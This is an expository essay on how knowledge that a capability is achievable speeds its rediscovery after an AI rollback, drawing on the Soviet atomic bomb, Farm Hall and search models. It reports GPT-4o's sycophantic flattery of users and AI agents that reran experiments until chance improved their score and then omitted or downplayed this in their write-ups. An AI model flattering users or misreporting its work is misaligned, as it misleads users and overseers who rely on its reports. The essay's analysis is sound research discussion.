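# How knowing that a capability is achievable speeds its rediscovery after a rollback

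## What a rollback undoes and what stays known

An AI developer can withdraw a released model and restore an earlier version. The withdrawn version stops running, but the people who built it, used it or read about it still know what it could do, and some of them know how it came to do it. A developer or a government may want to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but doing so gives them little time if people can quickly rediscover the lost ability. Most of the evidence on how quickly this happens comes from rivals copying each other. Examples range from the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 to the laboratories that reproduced OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 2024 and 2025.

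### Weights, checkpoints and rollbacks

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what it does. To produce each piece of a reply, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and combines them with the weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. Staff start with a base model that has already learned from a large amount of text, and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, several reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

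At any point during this process, the developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A rollback means withdrawing a model and going back to an earlier checkpoint.

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update, released on April 24 and 25, had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. By Sunday staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. This softened the behaviour without changing the weights. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public statement, attributed the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback.

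OpenAI published a fuller account on May 2. The update had combined several changes, meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The rollback removed the flattering model from ChatGPT, but the company still had a fairly specific idea of how to make another one. Sycophancy is a fault rather than a capability, but the same would hold for a capability, because restoring old weights doesn't erase what the staff have learned.

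A withdrawal doesn't necessarily destroy the newer weights either. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. The US government had ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access, according to the company statement quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reports that the government then lifted its export controls and Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return on July 1. Anthropic had evidently kept the weights, so nobody had to rediscover anything in those nineteen days. Rediscovery matters only when the later weights are unavailable, for example because the developer has deleted them or agreed to lock them away.

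### What an automated research run leaves behind

Until recently, the people who improved a model had usually chosen and run the experiments themselves, so they knew much about what produced the improvement. They may know less after an automated research run, in which AI agents (models that can use tools and work through many steps on their own) choose, run and judge most of the experiments.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes one such run. The problem was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The score ran from 0 (the strong model ended up no better than its teacher) to 1 (it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers). Two human researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, 800 hours in all, and reached 0.97 at a cost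 of about $18,000. When the researchers tried the winning method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, they found no statistically significant gain.

Other runs have been longer. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a single task, some lasting eight days. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

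If a developer undoes a run of this kind by deleting the weights of the models that the agents trained, much still remains. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues on Anthropic's run, gives an idea of how much. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and uploaded snapshots of their code to common storage, and a separate server scored their submissions. The researchers kept the important logs outside the agents' workspaces, so that no agent could delete them by accident, and later published code and datasets. They would also remember, at a minimum, that a score of 0.97 is reachable on a problem where their own best was 0.23.

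Some of these remains are less reliable than they look. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), an article for the research group Epoch AI, describes two models that were asked to invent a new training technique. Both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. One write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and the other left them out. A developer that kept only the write-ups could wrongly believe that the new techniques had improved the scores.

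People may also fail to understand a real result. Wen and colleagues found most of their agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but called a few of them alien. Anthropic's researchers could still work out what the agents had done and why, but the company warned that this might not last. If researchers lose that ability, a developer that deletes the code and logs along with the weights will have staff who know that the run succeeded but can say almost nothing about how it did.

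### Existence, direction and recipe

An existence proof demonstrates that something is possible, whether or not it shows how. The phrase comes from mathematics, where one can sometimes prove that an equation has a solution without being able to write it down. People who hear of a success, or watch it, may learn very different amounts, which we can divide into three grades. Existence knowledge is knowing only that someone has achieved the result. Direction knowledge is knowing which general approach achieved it. A recipe is enough detail (code, settings, data, the order of the steps) to carry the approach out.

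In an invented example, a laboratory builds a language model that can read the rules of a board game it has never seen and then play at the level of a strong club player. The laboratory later withdraws the model and deletes the weights. A member of the public who once lost a game to it has existence knowledge. An engineer at the laboratory has direction knowledge if she has heard that the team wrote a program to invent thousands of new games and had the model play them against itself. Whoever kept the game-inventing program, the reward settings and the training schedule has the recipe, along with a note that training collapses unless the short games come first, which may have taken the team a month to learn.

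The grades are not sharply separated. "It played against itself" is a direction, and "it played against itself in machine-made games" is a narrower one. People probably rarely know only that a capability is achievable, because news of a success usually includes some figures. Somebody who knows only that Anthropic's run took five days and cost $18,000 has learned that finding the answer does not require a year of experiments or a billion-dollar computer.

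Two methods from Wen and colleagues show how much detail a one-line description can leave out, even when the method is simple. One, an idea from their agents, is to train the strong model first on the examples its weak teacher is sure about, and then on all of them. In the full recipe, "sure about" means the top half by the teacher's confidence. The first phase takes two passes through the data and the second takes three, the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) halves between them, and the second phase must continue from the first phase's checkpoint. A competent researcher could probably guess most of this within a few attempts. Another method trains a probe on the model's internal activity, resamples the data, searches for better weights by random perturbation and averages sixteen separately trained models. Guessing its details from a one-line description would take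 far longer.

Someone still has to do the work even when the recipe is known. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a short, loosely specified prompt and that Sol then ran the later stages of Luna's training. Jason Liu of OpenAI later explained that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own training. Sol had to adapt it to a smaller model and run the job, which Liu estimated would have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks.

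The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar line in *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm. He separated detailed data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, from general ideas, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb. He argued that a suitably prepared developer may need only the idea and can figure out the details. He added that sometimes the "mere demonstration" that a thing is possible makes it more likely that somebody will try to replicate it and succeed. Bostrom put this remark under ideas, so his scheme does not separate existence from direction. But someone can know the first without the second. The person who lost the board game, for example, learned that the model could play but nothing about its training.

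Bostrom worried about attention because someone looking for a harmful technology faces a vast search, and pointing to a few potent options makes that search much easier. This helps explain why knowledge that survives a rollback should save time, since researchers also have to search, putting time and compute into approaches that fail before one works. A recipe saves nearly all of that time and compute, and direction knowledge saves the part that would go into trying the wrong approaches. Existence knowledge can make it reasonable to continue after many failures and easier to persuade funders, though it doesn't rule out any approach by itself.

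### What the earlier model does not know

Unlike the staff, the model restored by a rollback has no information from after its checkpoint was saved. If the laboratory saved the checkpoint in March and the board-game result came in June, the checkpoint contains no trace of the result. If a researcher asks the March model whether a language model can master unfamiliar games from the rules alone, it may well answer no.

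The researcher can change this by adding one sentence to the model's instructions, saying that a later version reached club strength at such games. The model will use that information for as long as the sentence stays in its context. OpenAI's staff also used the system prompt to alter GPT-4o's behaviour on that Sunday night in April 2025. Direction knowledge fits in a sentence too, but a recipe may need many pages of text and code, which an agent can read from files.

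The experiment that Owen and Bye describe has examples of both routes, training data and the prompt. The two models that tried to invent a technique had not seen a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, the training method used as the standard of comparison. Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, showed signs of having memorised its details. In a separate test, the researchers gave one of the older models the paper's text. None of the models that had the method, by either route, matched the score in the original paper. Putting information in the prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. This matters for rollbacks because, if the withdrawn model was doing the research, the developer has lost its best researcher along with the result and has to give the notes to a weaker one.

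### Replication, independent discovery and false credit

Replication is deliberately rebuilding what someone else has built, and it can start from any of the three grades of knowledge. Independent discovery is reaching the same result without learning of it from the first discoverer. The value of knowing is the difference between how long a team takes to replicate a result and how long the same team, with the same equipment, would have taken to discover it independently. Only one of these ever happens, so everyone who has put a number on the difference has had to estimate the other, and there are several ways to mistakenly attribute to existence knowledge time that something else saved.

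Suppose the first laboratory needed twenty-four months for its board-game model, and a rival showed its own eight months after the announcement. The announcement seems to have saved sixteen months, a threefold speed-up. But if the rival had already done twelve months of work before the news came, its total is twenty and the saving shrinks to four. Hardware may also have become cheaper, so that the rival could afford more experiments at once, and that might account for three of the four. Details may also have leaked. Bostrom mentions spies who obtain blueprints, and firms that take apart a competitor's product or hire away its employees. If an engineer from the first laboratory told the rival which training method to drop, direction knowledge saved the last month, and existence knowledge saved nothing.

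The opposite error is also possible. A replicator with less money or skill than the original team may take just as long, even though the news helped it a great deal.

When a developer rolls back its own model, almost all of what was known about the work stays known, because the people who would replicate it are the ones who did it or who work near them. They might know the whole recipe, or, if the run was automated and its records are gone, they might remember only a score. How long the rollback lasts depends on what they know and how much of the work of rediscovery that knowledge saves.

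## 1945 to 1949: the Soviet bomb after Hiroshima

In June 1945, two months before the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, seven scientists at a Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, estimated how long their country's lead would last. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) expected an arms race to be under way by the morning after the weapon was first demonstrated. They thought other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level if the Americans kept working. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and three weeks after Hiroshima.

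The forecast was good, but it is weaker evidence about the value of knowledge than it seems. The committee showed no calculation, though it did mention that the United States had needed roughly three years to complete the first stage of producing nuclear explosives. It therefore allowed other countries about as long as the original work had taken, or slightly longer.

Franck and colleagues wanted to put off any use of the bomb, partly so that rivals would enter the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", without being sure that it worked. This is an early argument for withholding the knowledge that a capability is achievable. They had less faith in keeping the physics secret, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and had enough experience to retrace the American steps within a few years, whatever the Americans tried to hide.

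Later official forecasts were less accurate. According to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular history on a commercial site, a CIA estimate issued only weeks before the test gave mid-1953 as the "most probable date" for a Soviet bomb. The physicist Rudolf Peierls recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that many soldiers and politicians in the West had thought the Soviet Union too backward to build a bomb for many years. Many scientists knew better, because they had met their Soviet colleagues before the purges cut off contact. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, was too optimistic and had promised a bomb for 1947.

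### What Soviet physicists knew before Hiroshima

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, the split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a small lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the chain reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount of uranium-235 that can sustain the reaction.

Much of the physics underlying the bomb was in the journals by March 1939. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* lists the discoveries that made the bomb possible. The published ones include the release of neutrons in fission, their approximate number and the identity of the uranium isotope that splits most readily. Among the unpublished ones is the realisation that a reactor would run with a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. Physicists in the United States, France, Germany and the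 Soviet Union independently reached that conclusion between June 1939 and February 1940.

In 1941 two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, went further and calculated a critical mass of 10 kilograms. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, describes their work in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Their calculation started from a published paper by Peierls. Peierls and Otto Frisch, working in Britain, had used the same paper for a secret memorandum arguing that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium rather than tons. So Soviet physicists had this direction knowledge without help from spies. The German invasion in June 1941 kept the Soviet result out of print and stopped most of the work.

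The next clue came in 1942, when the physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics. He rightly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. He knew only that somebody was trying to build a bomb, which is weaker than knowing that one could be built.

Soviet intelligence already had much better information. MAUD, a British committee of six physicists, had checked the argument of Frisch and Peierls and reported in July 1941 that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. The committee estimated that the work would take two or three years and proposed a method of separating the uranium. Its report reached Moscow that October. This was high-quality direction knowledge, but nobody there acted on it for almost a year. The German army was advancing on the city, and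 Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

Stalin finally ordered a research project on September 28, 1942. When Kurchatov read the British report late that year, he judged a bomb much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. But wartime recruiting was slow, and he had very little uranium.

The most detailed intelligence came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Americans designed their bombs. Around the end of 1944 he passed on key facts about plutonium, an element that reactors make from uranium and that can fuel a bomb. One was that plutonium nuclei often split spontaneously, which would start the reaction too early in the simple design where a gun fires one piece of the material into another. A plutonium bomb therefore needs implosion, in which explosives surrounding the core compress it. This gave Soviet physicists direction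 knowledge, because it told them which design to avoid. They had no plutonium to measure, so they could not yet have discovered the problem themselves.

In June 1945 Fuchs supplied a description of the implosion bomb that was detailed enough to be close to a recipe. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer also passed on design information between 1944 and 1946. But this information covered only the device itself, and the Soviets still had to find the uranium, build the reactors and extract the plutonium.

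### What Hiroshima changed

By the summer of 1945, Soviet leaders knew that the Americans were building a bomb. Agents had even reported that a plutonium device would be tested on July 10, six days before the actual test. Hiroshima showed them that the weapon worked and was more destructive than they had expected.

Hiroshima greatly increased the Soviet bomb project's budget and staff. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria had asked for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the whole project then employed perhaps 1,000 people, or fewer. On August 20, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree creating a special committee for the bomb and a directorate to manage the plants. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. By 1951, according to official figures, the project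 involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium.

The knowledge that a bomb was possible had its effect on Stalin, who controlled the money. Kurchatov had believed in the bomb since at least 1942 but had been unable to get the means to build it. Hiroshima showed Stalin both that a bomb was possible and that the United States had one and was willing to use it. Holloway thinks that in the short term Stalin feared American diplomatic pressure rather than an attack. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman had already told him of a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet memoirs report that Stalin remarked then that the project must go faster, but the decree came only after the bomb had destroyed a city. Stalin might have increased funding much less after a success that threatened nobody.

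That August the American government also published its official history of the project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), known as the Smyth Report. It covers the production of the nuclear explosives as well as the work at Los Alamos, so any reader could learn from it which directions to pursue across a whole industry. Peierls wrote that Soviet scientists used it, along with their secret information, to decide among the possible approaches. Some of the Soviet programme's speed after August 1945 was therefore probably due to the Smyth Report rather than to the news from Hiroshima.

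None of this supplied uranium, and in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get enough. Khariton and a colleague had searched Germany that spring and found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. According to Khariton, Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the first reactor. American troops had meanwhile removed about 1,000 tons from a part of Germany that the Soviet Union was about to occupy. The Soviet side did not discover the large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in its own occupation zone, until 1946.

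Kurchatov's experimental reactor started in December 1946, four years after Enrico Fermi's in Chicago. A larger one, to produce plutonium, followed in June 1948. The Soviet programme took 32 months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb, compared with about 31 for the Americans, although the Soviet designers had a description of the finished weapon before they began.

Peierls made a similar comparison for the whole effort, counting four years from the start of the crash programme to the test, about the same as for the Manhattan Project. If we count from Stalin's order of 1942 instead, the Soviet project took almost seven years. It does not look faster than the American project on either count. But the war had killed some 26 million Soviet citizens and wrecked the western part of the country, and Soviet industry had been much smaller than American industry even before the war. The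 knowledge could have saved years that were then lost to these handicaps.

### How much time the spies saved

Historians have roughly estimated how much time espionage saved the Soviet programme. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway believes it saved "months or even years". In his 2018 interview, Holloway said only that Soviet scientists could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly. MiGFlug reports that historians accept a figure of one to two years. Kurchatov wrote during the war that the intelligence had provided very important guidelines for research.

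Fuchs's description of the bomb may have saved less time than its detail suggests, because the designers would have had to wait for plutonium anyway. At Los Alamos, Robert Serber gave his introductory lectures to newly arrived scientists in April 1943, and the first test came 27 months later. Khariton's weapons laboratory opened in the spring of 1946. If his team had designed an implosion bomb without help, at the American pace, it would have finished in the summer of 1948, when the production reactor had only just started and the test was still a year away.

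The single fact about spontaneous fission, a sentence of direction knowledge, may have saved more time than many pages of recipe. Without it, Khariton's team might have spent those two years on a plutonium gun and discovered the mistake only when a reactor produced enough plutonium to measure. Although this is speculative, the mistake could easily have delayed the bomb by a year or more, because nothing else was holding the project up at that point.

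The recipe was also less useful because so few people could see it or trust it. Khariton and his colleagues checked everything in Fuchs's description because they could not be sure it was reliable. Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his information came from, so they worked out for themselves what he already knew and admired what they took to be his intuition. Beria trusted nobody, and at the 1949 test he asked a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 whether this one had looked the same.

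Knowing that a bomb was possible best explains why the Soviet crash programme began in August 1945, but it does little to explain why the programme took four years rather than three or six. That depended mostly on the uranium shortage and the building of the plants, though spies helped the scientists avoid wrong turnings. Without the spies, the Soviet Union would probably have had a bomb by 1951 or so. Its physicists could evidently design weapons themselves, since they later built a hydrogen bomb without useful stolen plans. If Stalin had kept the spies but given Kurchatov only his 400 extra people instead of a crash programme, it is hard to see how the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951.

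### The physicists at Farm Hall

Soviet scientists knew so much else that no one can measure how much the news of the bomb alone helped them. In 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that the most important information about the bomb was that it existed. A better test of this idea than the Soviet case had already taken place by accident in an English country house.

From July 1945 the British held ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, near Cambridge, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. They included Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's wartime uranium project. Gottstein (2016) writes in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* that by 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was possible in principle, but beyond Germany's means during the war and probably beyond its enemies' too. The German government gave up on a bomb in 1942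 and let the physicists continue working on a small reactor.

On the evening of August 6, 1945, the German nuclear physicists held at Farm Hall heard that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb. The German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (1945) records that Heisenberg did not believe any of it until the official announcement at nine o'clock. About a year earlier, a Foreign Office contact had asked him whether an American threat to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden could be real, and he had answered no "with complete conviction".

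The physicists now knew that a bomb had worked and roughly how much money and labour it had taken. They reasoned at once that if the Americans had employed that many people, they could have separated uranium-235 with methods that looked hopeless on a German budget. Paul Harteck suggested a hundred thousand mass spectrographs, instruments that separate atoms by weight, each producing about a milligram a day. Bernstein and Cassidy note in *Bomb Apologetics* that the Manhattan Project had produced its first highly enriched uranium this way. Others proposed diffusion or a photochemical process. Within an evening, news of the bomb and the scale of the project had led them to a short list of methods that included one that had worked.

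Heisenberg did less well at estimating the critical mass. Later that night he explained the bomb to Otto Hahn, the chemist who had discovered fission. If each fission releases two neutrons that cause two more fissions, about 80 doublings will split the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium. A neutron travels about 6 centimetres between collisions, in a random direction each time, so after 80 steps it will typically be about 54 centimetres (√80 × 6) from where it began. Heisenberg took this as the radius of the bomb and said it would weigh about a ton, but a uranium sphere of that radius weighs 13 tons, more than any bomber of the war could carry.

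The reasoning was wrong as well as the arithmetic. A lump of uranium only has to produce neutrons faster than it loses them through its surface, which it can do without being large enough to contain a neutron's whole wandering path over 80 generations.

On August 14 Heisenberg gave the other prisoners a lecture that treated the problem correctly. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, set out his method. It starts from an equation for the density of neutrons, N, at each point and time:

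∂N/∂t = D∇²N + ((ν − 1)/τ)N

The first term on the right describes neutrons spreading out, at a rate that depends on the diffusion coefficient D. The second describes their multiplication, where ν is the number of neutrons per fission and τ is the average time between fissions. At the critical size the two effects balance, so the density stays constant over time and the left-hand side is zero. The density inside the sphere then varies with the distance r from the centre as sin(r/l)/r, where l = √(Dτ/(ν − 1)). Heisenberg assumed a thick outer shell that scatters neutrons back without absorbing them, so the density there falls as 1/r. If neutrons diffuse equally easily in both materials, the two solutions join smoothly only when the sphere's radius is (π/2)l.

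His figures gave a radius of 6.2 centimetres. A uranium sphere of that size weighs about 19 kilograms, roughly 1/660 of the weight of the one he had described to Hahn eight days earlier.

Scholars still dispute whether Heisenberg worked this out in those eight days. Meyer and Schwarz argue that he had known for years that the answer was a matter of kilograms. A German report of 1942 gave a range of 10 to 100 kilograms, and Hahn remembered Heisenberg telling him 50. Meyer and Schwarz suggest that Heisenberg gave Hahn a crude picture because Hahn was a chemist, and that he had talked of tons earlier that evening in case the British were listening. Bernstein and Cassidy find the idea that he was hiding a deeper understanding absurd, and see no convincing evidence that he had done the calculation during the war. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, also concluded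 in *The German Uranium Project* (2000) that Heisenberg did not know how to calculate the critical mass in 1945. McCauley (2024) reopened the question in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*.

Bernstein and Cassidy seem to have the better case. Heisenberg had laughed in July at the idea that the house might contain microphones, and on the night of August 6 he told Hahn that he had "never worked it out", because he never believed anyone could obtain pure uranium-235. If that is true, the news removed his reason for not doing a calculation he could have done since 1940, but gave him no new physics. Bethe took much the same view. The biographical essay *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes him as saying that Heisenberg lacked critical information but could have derived it "if he had tried".

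This also limits what we can infer from the eight days. Heisenberg had used the same kind of equation in a report on reactors in 1939 and 1940. In *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, he told German officials in February 1942 that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of unimaginable force, and that a reactor could produce another explosive, the element now called plutonium. So he had direction knowledge long before Hiroshima. The prisoners also read the newspapers eagerly from August 7 and may have picked up further details there. The eight days are the time an expert took to finish one calculation in a field he knew well, after he became certain that it had an answer.

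Heisenberg was still a long way from a bomb. Sanders, in *Heisenberg and the German bomb*, writes that he did not understand what limits the force of the explosion. The uranium expands as it heats up, and the reaction stops before most of the material has split, so a designer needs to know how far the reaction will get. Bernstein and Cassidy conclude that the Germans had left all the really hard problems untouched. On the night of the Hiroshima announcement, Heisenberg told Hahn that Soviet physicists could build a bomb too, since "the whole thing is the method of separating isotopes". They could, but even with Stalin's full support, the Smyth Report and several spies, they obtained no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

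## 1950: Wiener's claim, worked out as a search problem

Norbert Wiener's remark about the atomic bomb comes from *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), a book for general readers about communication in machines and societies. In it, he objected to the American belief that a country can store up scientific secrets as it stores weapons. In the revised edition of 1954, this argument is in the chapter "Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy".

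Wiener treated science as codebreaking, with nature as the code. He wrote that a codebreaker most needs to know that a message is not gibberish, and that a common way to frustrate codebreakers is to mix in meaningless messages. Similarly, the largest single piece of information anyone could publish about atomic explosives was that they exist. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer works on it with a different attitude, and is "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". In Wiener's view, the United States had therefore given away the only secret about the bomb it might have kept. Able scientists and good laboratories were so widespread that others would need only a few years to repeat the work, and the Soviet Union had needed four.

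Wiener did not explain how he arrived at fifty per cent. The only delay he estimated came from wartime secrecy. Three secret projects ran into the same integral equation, which he had helped to solve, but they could not share the solution. He put the delay at six months to a year, and probably considerably more. Those teams lacked a worked-out method, which is closer to a recipe than to the bare knowledge that a solution exists.

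Galileo had rejected almost the same claim more than three centuries earlier. In Venice he heard that a Fleming had given Count Maurice of Nassau a glass that made distant objects look near. He went home to Padua and, by his own account, worked out the telescope that night. He wrote in *The Assayer* (1623) that knowing the instrument could be made had given him the will to think about the problem, but had not made the invention any easier.

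Galileo then explained that a single lens would not work, because flat glass changes nothing, a concave lens shrinks things, and a convex lens enlarges them but blurs them. Flat glass would add nothing to a pair either, so he tried a convex lens with a concave one. He passed over two convex lenses, which also make a telescope, though with an upside-down image. Galileo had a reputation to defend when he gave this account, and the word "glass" had already given him some direction knowledge. But he was right to separate wanting to search from knowing where to search, and a small model can show how much each helps.

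### Ten approaches, one of which may work

Suppose a laboratory wants to build some capability and can think of ten equally promising approaches. It assumes that at most one of them works, and puts the chance that one does at 0.3. A wrong approach fails every time it is tried, and the right one fails half the time because a bug or a badly chosen setting can ruin the trial. The best plan is to try each approach once and then go through the list again, because an approach that has just failed is less promising than an untested one.

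Now suppose the first ten trials all fail. There was a 0.7 chance that nothing would work, and a 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 chance that one approach works but its trial went wrong. The chance that something works is now

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18

The chance that one of the ten works falls to about 0.10 after a second failed round and about 0.05 after a third. A laboratory with no news from outside may reasonably give up at some point. For a laboratory that knows one of the ten works, the chance stays at 1 from the start, so after a failed round it only needs to run another.

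Each round then finds the answer with probability one half, so on average one failed round of ten trials comes before the successful one. In the successful round, the right approach is equally likely to come anywhere from first to tenth, which adds 5.5 trials on average, for a total of 15.5. A laboratory that also knows which approach works can repeat it until it succeeds, which takes 2 trials on average, and a laboratory with a complete recipe needs only 1.

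Knowing that a capability is achievable does not reduce the 15.5. A laboratory that lacks this knowledge but keeps searching will try the same approaches in the same order and take just as long, provided there is something to find. The knowledge helps only a laboratory that would otherwise not have started or would have stopped too soon.

Whether a laboratory starts or stops searching depends on how much the capability is worth compared with the cost of a trial. A first round has a 0.15 chance of success and uses about 9.3 trials on average, since a success ends it early. It is worth running only if the capability is worth more than the cost of about 62 trials (9.3/0.15). The threshold rises to 109 trials for a second round and 202 for a third. If the laboratory knows the capability is achievable, the threshold is 15.5 trials for every round.

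If the capability is worth 50 trials, only the informed laboratory starts. If it is worth 100, the uninformed laboratory gives up after one round and has a 50% chance of missing a capability that is achievable. If it is worth 1,000, the uninformed laboratory runs up to five rounds and has a 97% chance of finding an achievable capability, so knowing beforehand that it is achievable makes little difference.

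A laboratory that is sure of success but doesn't know which approach works can spend more money and run all ten at once. It then needs two rounds on average, which take no longer than two trials of the right approach, but it pays for twenty trials instead of two. Knowing that a capability is achievable can therefore save a lot of calendar time if it persuades somebody to pay for a crash programme. AI agents make it easier to search in parallel, as Anthropic did with its nine copies of Claude.

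The model overstates what a laboratory learns from a rival's success. The news shows that some approach works, but the model assumes it is one of the laboratory's ten. If there is a one-in-five chance that the rival used an eleventh, the laboratory starts with a 0.8 probability that the working approach is among its ten, and two failed rounds lower that to 0.5.

### Which approach to try first, and when to stop

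Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a related problem in economics. A searcher, whom he called Pandora, has several closed boxes, each of which costs something to open and contains an unknown reward. She can keep only the best reward she finds. Weitzman gave each box a reservation price, which is the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once she has found a reward larger than the reservation price of every closed box. One application he had in mind was research, where the boxes are technologies that might serve the same purpose.

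If every box contains either the same prize R or nothing, the reservation price is R − c/p, where c is the cost of opening the box and p is the chance that it holds the prize. Pandora should first open the box with the highest chance per dollar, and stop when c/p is greater than R for every remaining box. For the laboratory's first trial, p is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015, so the trial is worth making if the capability is worth more than about 67 times the cost of a trial. (The earlier figure of 62 is lower because each failure in a round makes the remaining approaches slightly more likely to work, whereas Weitzman's boxes are independent.) Once the laboratory knows that one of the ten works, p rises to 0.05 and the threshold falls to 20.

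This news multiplies every approach's chance by the same factor, 1/0.3, so the ranking stays the same. A laboratory that knows only that the capability exists should work through the same list in the same order, but go further down it before stopping.

More detailed news can change the order in which options are tried. In one of Weitzman's examples, a research department can develop either of two technologies. Alpha will save 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega has a 0.2 chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is worth far more on its own, but developing omega first is slightly better, because a big success would end the search and alpha would still be available after a failure. Suppose a competitor with the same two options announces a saving of 240. Only omega could have produced it, so the size of the saving shows which technology worked.

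Weitzman warned that the best strategy could become very complicated if the boxes were linked, because opening one would change the odds for the others. Adam's *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (1999) showed that reservation prices still work for a large class of searchers who learn while searching.

### Whether existence is half the answer

We can compare the two kinds of knowledge in bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Learning something that had probability p provides log₂(1/p) bits. The laboratory gave the capability a 0.3 chance, so learning that it exists provides log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.7 bits. Learning which of the ten approaches works provides another log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Learning that the capability exists thus provides about a third of the total information. With n equally likely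 approaches, that share is exactly half when the prior chance of success is 1/n, which here would be 0.1.

Wiener's estimate of half is too low when experts think something is nearly impossible but see only a few ways to do it. If the laboratory had put the chance of success at 0.01, knowing that a solution exists would provide 6.6 of the 10 bits. Heisenberg and his colleagues at Farm Hall were in roughly this position. The estimate is too high when people already expect success or have many approaches to choose from. At a prior chance of 0.9, knowing that a solution exists provides only 0.15 bits, or 4% of the total. Kurchatov had believed in the bomb since at least 1942, so he can't have learned many bits from Hiroshima.

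Bits measure how far news narrows the possibilities, which is not always proportional to the work it saves. Learning which direction to search (3.3 bits) cuts the average search from 15.5 trials to 2. Learning that an answer exists (1.7 bits) saves no work for a laboratory that would have kept searching anyway, but one that might have given up may never find the answer without it.

### Whether people persist for longer

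Payne and Duggan (2011), in *Giving up problem solving*, tested whether people respond to the odds in this way. They told people accurately how likely a puzzle was to have a solution, then gave them unsolvable puzzles about measuring water with jars. People kept trying longer when told a solution was more likely.

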